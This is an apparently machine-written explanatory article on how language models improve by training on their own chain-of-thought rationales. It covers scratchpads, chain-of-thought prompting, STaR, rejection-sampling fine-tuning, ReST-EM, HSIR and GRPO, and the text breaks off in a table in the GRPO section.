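# How language models improve by training on their own chain-of-thought reasoning

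## What a rationale is and how a model can learn from its own

Several methods train a language model on its own reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a check picks out the better ones, and further training makes the model more likely to write solutions like them. These methods rest on a finding from 2021 and 2022 that large language models solve many more arithmetic and logic problems when they write out intermediate steps than when they answer immediately. Worked solutions therefore became valuable training material. People write them slowly and at some cost, whereas a model can produce them in bulk, though of mixed quality.

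### Basic terms

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce a reply, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply ends. Under greedy decoding, the program always picks the most likely token. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get many different replies. The temperature, T, sets how random the draw is. The program divides the model's raw score for each token, zᵢ, by T before turning the scores into probabilities, which makes the probability of token i proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). When T is close to zero, sampling is almost the same as greedy decoding, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. Self-training needs sampling because it requires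 different replies to choose from.

There are two ways to change what a model writes. Prompting adds instructions or worked examples to the text that the model continues. It leaves the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, unchanged, so the effect lasts only as long as the prompt is there. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further. It changes the weights, so the effect carries over to every later prompt.

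A rationale is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. It is also called a chain of thought, or a trace when it is long. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a short example in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? Asked for the answer alone, the model wrote 27. When it wrote a rationale first, it calculated 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered 9.

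### Scratchpads and chain-of-thought prompting

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) applied an earlier form of the idea to program execution and arithmetic. They trained models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, the scratchpad records the 6, the carried 1 and then the 8. Models trained with scratchpads on sums of up to eight digits could solve some sums of nine and ten digits, while models without them failed completely. When evaluating polynomials, a scratchpad raised accuracy from 8.8% to 20.1% for a large model given only four worked examples in its prompt, and from 31.8% to 50.7% for a smaller model fine-tuned on 10,000 polynomials.

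Scratchpads did not help everywhere. When Nye and colleagues fine-tuned a model on just 374 human-written Python problems, it predicted the programs' output correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one. To fix this, they added programs that the model had written itself to the training data, which raised accuracy with the scratchpad and lowered it without one. This was an early case of training a model on its own output.

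Wei and colleagues dropped the training. They wrote eight question-and-answer pairs by hand and put them before each test question. One version of the prompt included a short rationale before each of the eight answers, and the control version gave only the answers. They used greedy decoding and the same eight examples for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. One of these was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that became a standard test of such methods. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems that some of the models solved. PaLM and LaMDA came from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex came from OpenAI.

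| Model (parameters) | Answer alone | Rationale first |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM (540 billion) | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| Codex | 19.7 | 63.1 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion) | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM (8 billion) | 4.9 | 4.1 |

The best earlier result, from a fine-tuned system, was 55%. Small models did not improve, since they wrote fluent rationales that made no sense. Rationales didn't help on easy problems either. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on single-operation questions with or without them.

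Three variants of the prompt helped narrow down the cause. On GSM8K, LaMDA scored 5.4% when the examples had only an equation before the answer, 6.4% when a row of dots replaced the reasoning, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. All three scores are close to the control's 6.5%. The gain therefore depends on reasoning written out in words before the answer. Extra tokens alone do not produce it, and neither does calling up relevant knowledge.

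The content of the worked examples in the prompt seems to matter less. Later in 2022, Kojima and colleagues got much of the effect with no examples, by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Other researchers found that even examples with faulty reasoning can help. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) took this as a sign that the form of the steps in the prompt matters at least as much as their content.

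### Why the steps help

One explanation for why writing out reasoning helps is that it lets a model do more steps in sequence. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. It can do many computations in parallel within one pass, but the number of layers limits how many it can do in sequence. If each step of a problem depends on the result of the previous one, a long enough problem needs more layers than the model has. Writing down a step avoids this limit because the next pass can read the result as input and build on it from the first layer.

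Li and colleagues proved a formal version of this. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, which are those that logic circuits can solve when their depth doesn't grow with the input. With T written steps, and internal vectors that grow with the logarithm of the input length, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) reports that a chain growing only with the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input adds significant power on sequential problems.

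A single pass still has room for many sequential steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated that Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model can perform at most 11,662 elementary operations in sequence per token at its maximum input length. Doubling the input length adds only 20 operations to that bound. This fits the flat result on one-step problems, which need no more sequential steps than one pass provides.

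Theorems like Li's show that suitable weights exist, but not that trained models use their rationales this way. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach on it. It proves that a transformer, however it was trained, cannot exceed this ceiling once its rationale is replaced with text that does not depend on the rationale's content. The researchers tested transformers on tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements, a task whose ceiling is no better than guessing. Small transformers solved it at every length with their written steps and dropped to chance when the researchers erased those steps. The theorem also accounts for the result with the row of dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment, since dots carry no results forward.

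Erasing the rationale lowered open reasoning models' accuracy on competition mathematics by 52 to 82 percentage points, but shuffling its sentences did no harm. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of a rationale, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Some of the drop therefore occurs because erasing the rationale removes an answer the model had already written down. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible on these problems without a rationale, so the figures measure how heavily these models depend on their rationales and do not prove that the problems require one.

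A second explanation looks at the training data. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, start from the question "What is the climate of France's capital?" Encyclopedia pages about France name its capital, and pages about Paris describe its climate, but few pages link France directly to an oceanic climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can join two facts that it has often seen, where a direct answer would need a link that it has hardly ever seen. In symbols, if A is what the question gives, C what it asks for and B the fact between them, and if B carries all of A's influence on C, then

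P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) P(B|A).

The model can estimate both factors on the right well, because each joins things that occur together in its training text.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a simple version, in which variables form a chain and the model trains only on neighbouring pairs. The training data never show two distant variables together, so the ideal model's direct estimate of one from the other is a uniform guess. Estimating through the variables in between gives a blend of the truth and a uniform guess, which is always closer to the truth. They then trained small transformers from scratch on artificial worlds of 100 linked variables, keeping certain pairs apart throughout training. When each training sample showed only a neighbourhood of related variables, writing intermediate variables brought the estimates for the separated pairs much closer to the true values. When samples showed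 nearly all variables at once, the intermediate steps added almost nothing. The steps also failed to help when the variables that appeared together were mostly unrelated, since the model then had no reliable links to chain. For pairs that did appear together in local samples, the direct estimate was already almost perfect.

The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns what a model can compute in a pass and the other what it has had the data to learn, but they predict somewhat different patterns of gains. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed over 100 papers, tested 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits mainly in mathematics and logic, with much smaller ones elsewhere. This fits the serial account better. If chain of thought helped mainly by joining scattered facts, general-knowledge questions that cross topics should also gain a lot.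 The artificial worlds in the other experiment were also far simpler than ordinary text.

### Prompting models that already reason

Telling a model to think step by step has become much less useful since 2022. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) explains that recent models are trained on so many step-by-step solutions that they write them without being asked. A 2025 report by Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, found that the instruction helps models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but barely helps dedicated reasoning models.

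Reasoning still helps language models, but they have learned to do it without being asked. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) examined what the "direct" answers in such comparisons contain. They told 29 open models to show no working at all, yet on GSM8K a third of the replies still ran past a few words. In a sample of long replies to a milder request, 63% contained a reasoning step. To get a truly direct answer, they began the reply themselves and cut it off after at most 16 tokens. They also tested Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on competition mathematics with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought prompting raised its score by 2.7 points over requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones. The flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept a request with reasoning switched off.

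### The rationale as a hidden variable

A compact way to write all this treats the rationale as a quantity that stands between question and answer. For a question x, a rationale r and an answer y, the probability that the model gives answer y is

p(y|x) = Σᵣ p(r|x) p(y|x,r),

where the sum runs over every rationale the model could write. The factor p(r|x) is the chance of writing a particular rationale, and p(y|x,r) is the chance of giving answer y after it. It is the same kind of sum as in the example of France's capital, with a whole text in place of the fact in the middle. Nobody can add up all possible texts, but sampling gives an estimate. Self-consistency, which samples many rationales and takes the answer that most of them reach, is a rough way of finding the y with the largest p(y|x).

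The formula also shows how selection can help. Suppose a model writes a sound rationale 30% of the time and a faulty one otherwise, and gets the right answer after 90% of the sound ones and 10% of the faulty ones. Its accuracy is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 34%. If we keep only the samples with the right answer, 0.27 / 0.34, or 79%, of them have sound rationales. If fine-tuning on these samples taught the model to write sound rationales that often on new questions, and changed nothing else, its accuracy on those questions would rise to about 74%. This selection requires checking only the answers, not the rationales. However, about a fifth of the training texts would contain faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

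### The argument for self-improvement

Self-improvement here means a rise in a model's performance from training on outputs that the model itself produced. The case for expecting it has four premises:

1. Writing a rationale raises the chance of a right answer.
2. A verifier can pick out the better outputs from several.
3. Training on those outputs moves the gain into the weights.
4. The improved model writes better training data, so that the process can repeat.

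The experiments above support the claim that reasoning raises accuracy, but only for large models and problems with several steps. On one set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, a rationale lowered GPT-3's score from 79.5% to 73.5%.

A verifier judges a model's output. It can be an answer key, a program, a proof checker, another model or the model itself, and it determines which outputs the training rewards. How reliably passing the check indicates good reasoning depends on the task. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's rationales that had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and all but one or two were sound. They attributed this to the difficulty of getting a number right by chance, and warned that models reach the right answer through faulty reasoning much more often on multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions.

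A verifier can also only choose among outputs that turn up. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, it fails k times in a row with probability (1−p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k.

For a problem that the model solves one time in twenty, pass@1 (ordinary accuracy) is 5%, pass@20 is 64%, and pass@100 is over 99%. If the model has no chance of solving a problem, more samples won't help. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and two models with the same average accuracy can have different pass@k. A model that solves every problem half the time and one that always solves half the problems but never the rest both have a pass@1 of 50%, but at ten samples the first reaches 99.9% and the second stays at 50%. This difference matters for self-training because only the first model has correct solutions to learn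 from on problems it sometimes fails.

Moving the gain into the weights could mean that a model learns to write good rationales without special prompting, or that it learns to do without them. Nye and colleagues' fine-tuning and the behavior of current models show that the first happens. The theorem of He and colleagues limits the second. On tasks where a transformer's accuracy without written steps has a low ceiling, no training will remove that ceiling, so the model must still write out the steps for each problem to keep its accuracy.

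Because of the last premise, the procedure can be repeated in a loop for further gains. In the numerical example, a second round of sampling and selection would raise the share of sound rationales from 79% to 97% and accuracy to about 88%. With further rounds, accuracy would approach 90% but not exceed it, because nothing in that example improves the step from a sound rationale to the answer. A real model might do better if practice on some problems enabled it to solve others, or worse if errors that the verifier missed accumulated. The loop is on-policy when each round trains on text sampled from the current model rather than on a fixed set of texts. The Self-Taught Reasoner of 2022, an early version of this procedure, fine-tunes a model on rationales that reach a known answer.

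Self-training differs from several processes with similar names. Distillation trains a weaker model to imitate text from a stronger one. It is often an efficient way to get a capable small model, but the stronger model must already have the ability. A model can also improve its answer within one prompt by revising a draft, voting among its own answers or searching among possible next steps, as in tree of thoughts, but this doesn't change its weights. Such methods become part of self-training only when their results go into the training data. AI systems that do AI research write the code, design the experiments or change the methods people use to build later models, whereas in the self-training described here, people design the procedure and the model supplies the text.

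## Training on rationales that reach the right answer

The simplest test of a rationale is whether it reaches the right answer. It requires only questions with known answers, which are far easier to find than questions with worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this test to build the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR). At the time, a model prompted with a few example rationales was usually less accurate than one fine-tuned to give answers directly.

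### The STaR loop

STaR starts from a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten example questions with rationales. It then repeats four steps:

1. The model reads the examples and a training question, then writes a rationale and an answer. It makes one attempt at each question, by greedy decoding.
2. A program discards every attempt whose answer differs from the known one.
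3. The researchers fine-tune the original pretrained model on the attempts that remain.
4. The fine-tuned model takes over as the writer in step 1.

The loop ends when accuracy stops rising. The full method also shows the model the answer as a hint on questions it failed. The GPT-J accuracy figures below come from the version without hints.

Zelikman and colleagues restarted training from the original model in every round to avoid overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training texts and does worse on new questions. Each round therefore affects the next only through the text its model writes. The method selects rationales only by their answers, so it assumes that rationales leading to right answers are generally better than those leading to wrong ones.

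### The filter as a reward

The filter looks like a rule of thumb, but it follows from a standard method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. For a training question xᵢ with known answer yᵢ, the model writes rationale r and answer y with probability p(r,y|xᵢ). Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 otherwise. The expected total reward is

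J = Σᵢ Σ p(r,y|xᵢ) · 1[y = yᵢ],

where the inner sum runs over all possible rationales and answers, and 1[y = yᵢ] is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. J is the number of training questions that the model should get right, on average, with one sample each.

To raise J, training moves the weights along the gradient ∇J, the direction in which J rises fastest. The reward does not depend on the weights, so only p changes. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, we can write ∇p as p · ∇log p, which gives

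∇J = Σᵢ Σ p(r,y|xᵢ) · 1[y = yᵢ] · ∇log p(r,y|xᵢ).

The factor p(r,y|xᵢ) makes the inner sum an average over the model's own samples. We can therefore estimate it by sampling an attempt, computing ∇log p for that text and multiplying by the reward, which is the policy-gradient method. The reward is one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one, so only right attempts contribute, and each contributes ∇log p, the same gradient that ordinary fine-tuning uses to make a text more likely. Discarding the wrong attempts and fine-tuning on the rest is thus a policy-gradient step with a zero-one reward.

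STaR only approximates this formula, and Zelikman and colleagues name two differences. The formula requires random samples, whereas STaR uses greedy decoding, which makes the estimate less noisy but may bias which rationales the model explores. The formula also holds only for samples from the current weights, but STaR takes many gradient steps on one batch, so after the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated model.

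The formula also shows that the filter prevents the model from learning directly from questions it always fails, because they add nothing to the gradient. Failed attempts at other questions have no effect either, whereas later methods such as GRPO, which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also make failed attempts less likely.

### What GPT-J learned

Zelikman and colleagues tested STaR on GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters. The benchmarks included CommonsenseQA, which has five-option questions about everyday knowledge, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out (in a grocery cart), and GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

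| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted for the answer alone | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted for a rationale | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |

The comparison with answer-only fine-tuning is the fairest, because both models were trained on the task. STaR scored higher on both benchmarks while training on fewer questions. The filter kept attempts at 69.7% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and only 25.0% of those in GSM8K. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after fine-tuning on answers alone.

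However, the model still failed nine in ten GSM8K problems after 36 rounds. On CommonsenseQA, most of the advantage depended on keeping the example rationales in the prompt during fine-tuning. Without them, accuracy was 60.9%, barely above answer-only fine-tuning.

The rationales themselves also seem to have improved. Zelikman and colleagues took 50 questions that GPT-J answered correctly both before and after training, and asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for a sample of them. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's rationale above the prompted model's than the reverse. They also preferred the trained model's rationales to ones written by people, but the human-written ones were poor. In a later version of the human-written dataset, one sentence about rivers and valleys appears more than 400 times.

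Addition is the clearest example of how one round of training can prepare the model for the next. GPT-J had to add two numbers of one to five digits, writing out each column and carry in a scratchpad. At the start, when it was only prompted, it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. Each round drew 10,000 sums, about 2,000 of each length, so the first round could supply fewer than 20 correct two-digit examples. Without hints, the model generally did badly on sums of one length until it did well on sums one digit shorter. Training on sums it could already solve helped it solve longer ones, and its correct solutions to those were then added to the training data.

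Zelikman and colleagues concluded that the first round of training works only if the model's prompted accuracy is already above chance. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to improve this way even on addition.

"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" reports that trying to find more right answers by sampling more rationales per question, at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, consistently produced worse models. The higher temperatures made the rationales more random, so more of them reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and training on those hurt performance on new problems. The model's scratchpads also gradually turned into nonsense, and it stopped improving.

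### Right answers from unsound rationales

The trouble with higher temperatures shows that the assumption behind the filter can fail, because unsound reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. As an invented example, suppose that 40% of a model's rationales are sound and always lead to the right answer, and that the model guesses at random after the rest. With five options, a guess succeeds one time in five, so the filter keeps 40% + 60% × 0.2 = 52% of all attempts. Of these, 12 / 52, or 23%, contain unsound reasoning. With two options, it keeps 40% + 60% × 0.5 = 70%, and 30 / 70, or 43%, are unsound.

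In general, if a share s of rationales is sound and a guess is right with probability g, the unsound share of the training data is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

If a guess at a numerical answer is right one time in a hundred, about 1.5% of the rationales that pass the filter are unsound. The filter lowers the unsound share in all three cases, from 60% before filtering. If the model then wrote sound rationales as often as they appeared in its training data, a second round would cut the unsound share to 6% with five options and 27% with two.

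This is optimistic because real models guess better than chance. On CommonsenseQA, simple cues such as similarity between the words of the question and an option raise accuracy to about 30% without any reasoning. At that rate, 31% of the kept rationales in the example would be unsound instead of 23%. If a model can already produce the right answer and its rationale has no effect on that answer, g is 1, so the filter removes nothing and repeating the loop would not help.

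Zelikman and colleagues collected examples from CommonsenseQA of poor rationales that reached the right answer. Asked what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that science would increase knowledge and chose "increased knowledge", which restates the question without explaining the choice. Asked where one can gain knowledge other than from school or text, it wrote that the answer was a meeting and gave no reason. A third question was about a small dog barking after a squirrel that ran home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the dog was barking up a tree. The remark about squirrels is true but irrelevant to the answer. All three rationales would pass the filter because their answers were right.

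In *Improving Language Model Reasoning with Self-motivated Learning*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) state the assumption as a comparison: a rationale that leads to the right answer should be better than one that leads to a wrong answer. This version is safer because it can hold on average even when a large share of the kept rationales are poor. They also repeated STaR with a newer model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. STaR scored higher than fine-tuning on answers alone on GSM8K (17.3% against 12.6%) and on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic problems (72.8% against 11.7%). But it scored much lower on CommonsenseQA (63.6% against 76.6%), the reverse of the result with GPT-J.

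Lucky guesses can explain only part of this. On a test of reasoning about dates, which also offers five or six options, STaR beat answer-only fine-tuning by 17 points. Probably the more important difference is that date problems take several steps, while questions about everyday knowledge usually don't. When a model can learn CommonsenseQA well from answers alone, writing a rationale may mostly give it another chance to make a mistake. Prompting for rationales had already lowered GPT-3's score on everyday knowledge in the same way.

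The calculation suggests that checking answers should be nearly enough for mathematics, as it was for LaMDA on GSM8K, but newer measurements cast some doubt on this. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that 26% of the correct answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, came with flawed reasoning, as judged by the AI model Claude. *FAPO* (2025) reports 20% to 40% across several models. These rates depend on how strict the judge is, and the problems may be harder than those in GSM8K. Even so, blind guessing cannot explain how so many answers with flawed reasoning were correct.

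*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes six types of solutions in which a small Qwen model reached the right answer despite flawed reasoning. Human reviewers helped sort the solutions. In one type, the "miracle step", the model jumps to a crucial result or to the final answer without the reasoning needed to get there. The answer apparently comes from somewhere other than the written steps, as in the example of the dog and the squirrel.

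Researchers have also tried checking the steps. *Beyond Correctness* scored each step of the correct solutions with a separate model and dropped the worst-scoring half, which removed 66% of the flawed ones. Dropping half at random would have removed about 50%, so the check helps, but by these figures about 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) instead has a program recompute the arithmetic in each solution before fine-tuning. This requires no human labor, but it can only check steps that contain calculations.

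However, stricter filtering is not always better. *FAPO* found that solutions with flawed reasoning but correct answers were most common early in reinforcement learning, when they helped the model improve quickly. Later in training, rewarding them held it back. A weak model may produce few fully sound solutions, and a partly wrong one can still teach it something about the right approach.

### Expert iteration and the successors of STaR

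STaR's loop of producing better outputs and then imitating them comes from research on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) called the method expert iteration. A neural network, called the apprentice, picks moves quickly, while a slower program, called the expert, searches through possible continuations of the game. The apprentice plays games to produce positions, the expert finds good moves for those positions, and the apprentice trains to imitate those moves. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's search, which makes the expert stronger for the next round.

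They tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained to imitate a search program played about as well as the program, winning 87 of 162 games. When the network guided the search, the program beat its original version in 97% of games. Doubling the original program's search effort raised its win rate only to 56%. The final system, which learned from scratch by expert iteration, defeated MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

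Anthony and colleagues explained the speed of learning by two gaps. The gap between expert and apprentice limits how much the apprentice can gain in a round, and the gap that remains after training shows how much of that possible gain it missed. In STaR, the language model is the apprentice, and checking its answers against the key replaces the expert. This check is much weaker than a search program because it never finds a better rationale than the model wrote, and it works only where someone already knows the answer. It can only accept or reject a single greedy attempt, but when the model samples many random attempts, the check can pick out a success on a question that the model usually fails, so the relevant gap becomes the one between pass@1 and pass@k.

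Two methods from 2023 took up the idea of many attempts. The table compares them with STaR.

| Method | Attempts per question | Temperature | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 1 | greedy | until accuracy levels off |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | up to 100 | 0.7 | 1 |
| ReST-EM | 32 or 64 | 0.7 | up to 3 |

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced rejection-sampling fine-tuning in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They first fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA models on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each model then wrote 100 solutions to every training question. A program removed solutions with wrong answers or calculations and kept one for each distinct list of equations. The researchers added the remaining solutions to the human-written ones and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the whole set.

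Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 43.0% to 49.1% for the 13-billion one. The 33-billion model did not improve (54.6% before, 54.5% after), even though it produced the most correct solutions, nearly 89 per question. Only 2.8 per question were distinct, compared with about 5.3 for the smaller models, because the large model had overfitted the training set and kept repeating the same solutions. Keeping all the duplicates made little difference to accuracy, so the benefit came from having different ways to solve a problem. Pooling solutions from several models raised the smallest model's accuracy to 49.3%, though it was then learning partly from other models.

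ReST-EM, from Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, makes many attempts and also repeats the loop. The EM stands for expectation-maximization, a general method for fitting models that contain hidden quantities. For one question x, let p be the model's distribution over complete outputs and q any distribution that contains only correct outputs. Then

log P(correct|x) ≥ −KL(q‖p),

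where KL measures how far q is from p and is zero when they are the same. The first step of each round chooses the best q for the current model, which is p restricted to correct outputs. Sampling and filtering draws from exactly this distribution. The second step changes the weights to bring p closer to q, which is what fine-tuning does. If both steps were exact, the average log-probability of a correct answer on the training questions could never fall. The argument says nothing about new questions.

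It also suggests how to balance the data, because it gives every question the same weight. Pooling all the correct solutions gives more weight to questions that the model solves more often. With 32 attempts per question, a question that the model solves 90% of the time supplies about 29 solutions, and one that it solves 10% of the time supplies about 3. To limit this imbalance, Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem.

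On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, ReST-EM raised the accuracy of the larger of two Google PaLM 2 models by 6.3 points and the smaller by 5.9. Repeating the loop helped somewhat more than taking extra samples in one round. One round with three times as many samples reached 40.3%, while the second and third normal rounds reached 41.0% and 41.9%. On APPS, a set of programming tasks with test cases, there are only about a third as many training problems, and accuracy on new tasks fell in the second round while accuracy on the training tasks kept rising.

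Singh and colleagues also compared training on human solutions with training on the model's own, using one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions. The model's own solutions worked better, perhaps because they were closer to what it would write anyway. They also compared restarting from the original model each round, as STaR does, with continuing to train the latest model, as the earlier method ReST does. Continuing from the latest model did about as well on APPS but clearly worse on a different programming benchmark.

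Rejection sampling and ReST-EM both worked at a sampling temperature that had ruined STaR's results. The reason is unclear, but the models and checks differed. STaR's model, GPT-J, solved 3% of GSM8K problems when prompted, so a large share of its right answers may have been luck. Yuan and colleagues started from models that had already learned from human solutions, and they also checked the calculations. ReST-EM used PaLM 2, which was far stronger than GPT-J, and the test cases in APPS are hard to pass by luck. The effect of model size also differed between the two studies, since rejection sampling failed on the largest LLaMA while ReST-EM worked slightly better on the larger PaLM 2. The lack of variety in the largest LLaMA's solutions seems to explain its failure better than its size does.

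The basic recipe is still in use. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) calls it the backbone of self-training on reasoning. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) proposed extending it to written records of a search, including failed attempts. The method in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) includes a step that uses the filter to shorten reasoning. The model rewrites its own solution and is trained on the new version only if it is shorter, complete and still correct.

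### Too many easy problems

Current reasoning models write much longer rationales than GPT-J did, which creates new problems for the filter. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) studied these problems in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GSM8K and MedQA, a set of four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models first learned to write long rationales from about 1,000 example solutions per benchmark, written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They then trained on their own solutions to the remaining questions.

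On MedQA, most of the solutions that passed the filter were for easy questions. The largest model attempted each question ten times, and on more than 500 questions every attempt failed. Many of the correct solutions were also repetitive. When Zhong and colleagues trained the smallest model on the most repetitive solution to each question, it was less accurate and wrote longer answers than when they trained it on randomly chosen solutions. Training on the shortest solutions reduced the amount of text but also lowered accuracy.

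Their remedy, HSIR, has one part for each problem. To get more solutions to hard questions, it searches failed attempts for a step that already states the right answer. It cuts the rationale there, tells the model to stop reasoning and has it write a final answer five times. HSIR then adds any correct results to the training data. Among questions with no correct solution in ten attempts, nearly 70% had at least one attempt that this method could turn into a correct solution.

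The other part removes repetitive solutions. It measures how varied the model's internal vectors are across a solution, since repeated steps produce similar vectors. It then drops solutions that score more than half a standard deviation below the average for the same question. This can discard good solutions in mathematics, where consecutive steps may look alike and all be necessary.

The table shows accuracy in percent after three rounds, or after one round for rejection sampling. The last two columns are averages over the three models and both benchmarks. Length is in tokens.

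| Training | MedQA, 1.5B | MedQA, 7B | Average accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example solutions only | 38.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 1,536 |
| STaR | 38.5 | 61.6 | 64.8 | 1,288 |
| Rejection sampling | 42.4 | 64.9 | 67.4 | 1,292 |
| ReST-EM | 45.5 | 65.3 | 69.7 | 1,114 |
| HSIR | 46.6 | 68.7 | 71.3 | 896 |
| DeepSeek-R1's solutions to all questions | 46.6 | 74.0 | 70.5 | 1,392 |

STaR lowered the smallest model's MedQA score from 38.1% to 36.0% in the first round, and two more rounds only returned it to about its starting level. On GSM8K, the same procedure raised that model's score from 64.0% to 72.0%. This pattern would be expected if right answers are weaker evidence of good reasoning on multiple-choice questions, where a model can guess correctly. But STaR also trained on far less text than ReST-EM (about 6,000 solutions per round, compared with about 50,000), so the comparison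 does not isolate the effect of lucky guesses.

HSIR's average is slightly higher than that of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions to every question, due to its GSM8K results. On MedQA, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 5 points higher when trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions than on its own. A version of HSIR that trains on pairs of right and wrong solutions averaged 73.4% with 885 tokens per answer.

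Which of the remedy's two parts helped more depended on the benchmark. On MedQA, the smallest model scored 41.6% after one round of ReST-EM. Rescuing failed attempts raised this to 44.5%, removing repetitive solutions raised it to 42.7%, and doing both raised it to 45.3%. On GSM8K, removing repetitive solutions helped more than rescuing failed attempts.

Rescuing failed attempts may also let in more unsound reasoning. A long rationale about a four-option question can reach the right option for a bad reason before moving on to a wrong one, and cutting it at the right option turns the bad reasoning into a training example. Zhong and colleagues find the cutting point by matching text. Accuracy improved when they instead used a language model to judge whether a step reached the answer, but this needed more computation. Rescue is also impossible when no attempt at a question states the right answer,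 so the model still gets no training data from the questions furthest beyond its ability.

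## Reinforcement learning on rationales

Rejection sampling discards failed attempts, although they show what the model tends to write when it goes wrong. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses both failed and successful attempts. A program checks each attempt, and training raises the probability of those that pass and lowers the probability of those that fail.

### Group relative policy optimization

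*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used algorithm for this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It works in four steps:

1. The current model writes a group of G attempts at the same question, sampled at random.
2. A verifier gives each attempt i a reward rᵢ, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. A program computes each attempt's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average.
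4. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

The formula for the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. With two correct attempts out of eight, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The correct attempts get 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and the wrong ones get −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. A filter would keep the two correct attempts with equal weight and drop the six wrong ones.

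More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, a correct attempt gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). A rare success or a rare failure therefore has a large effect on the update.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
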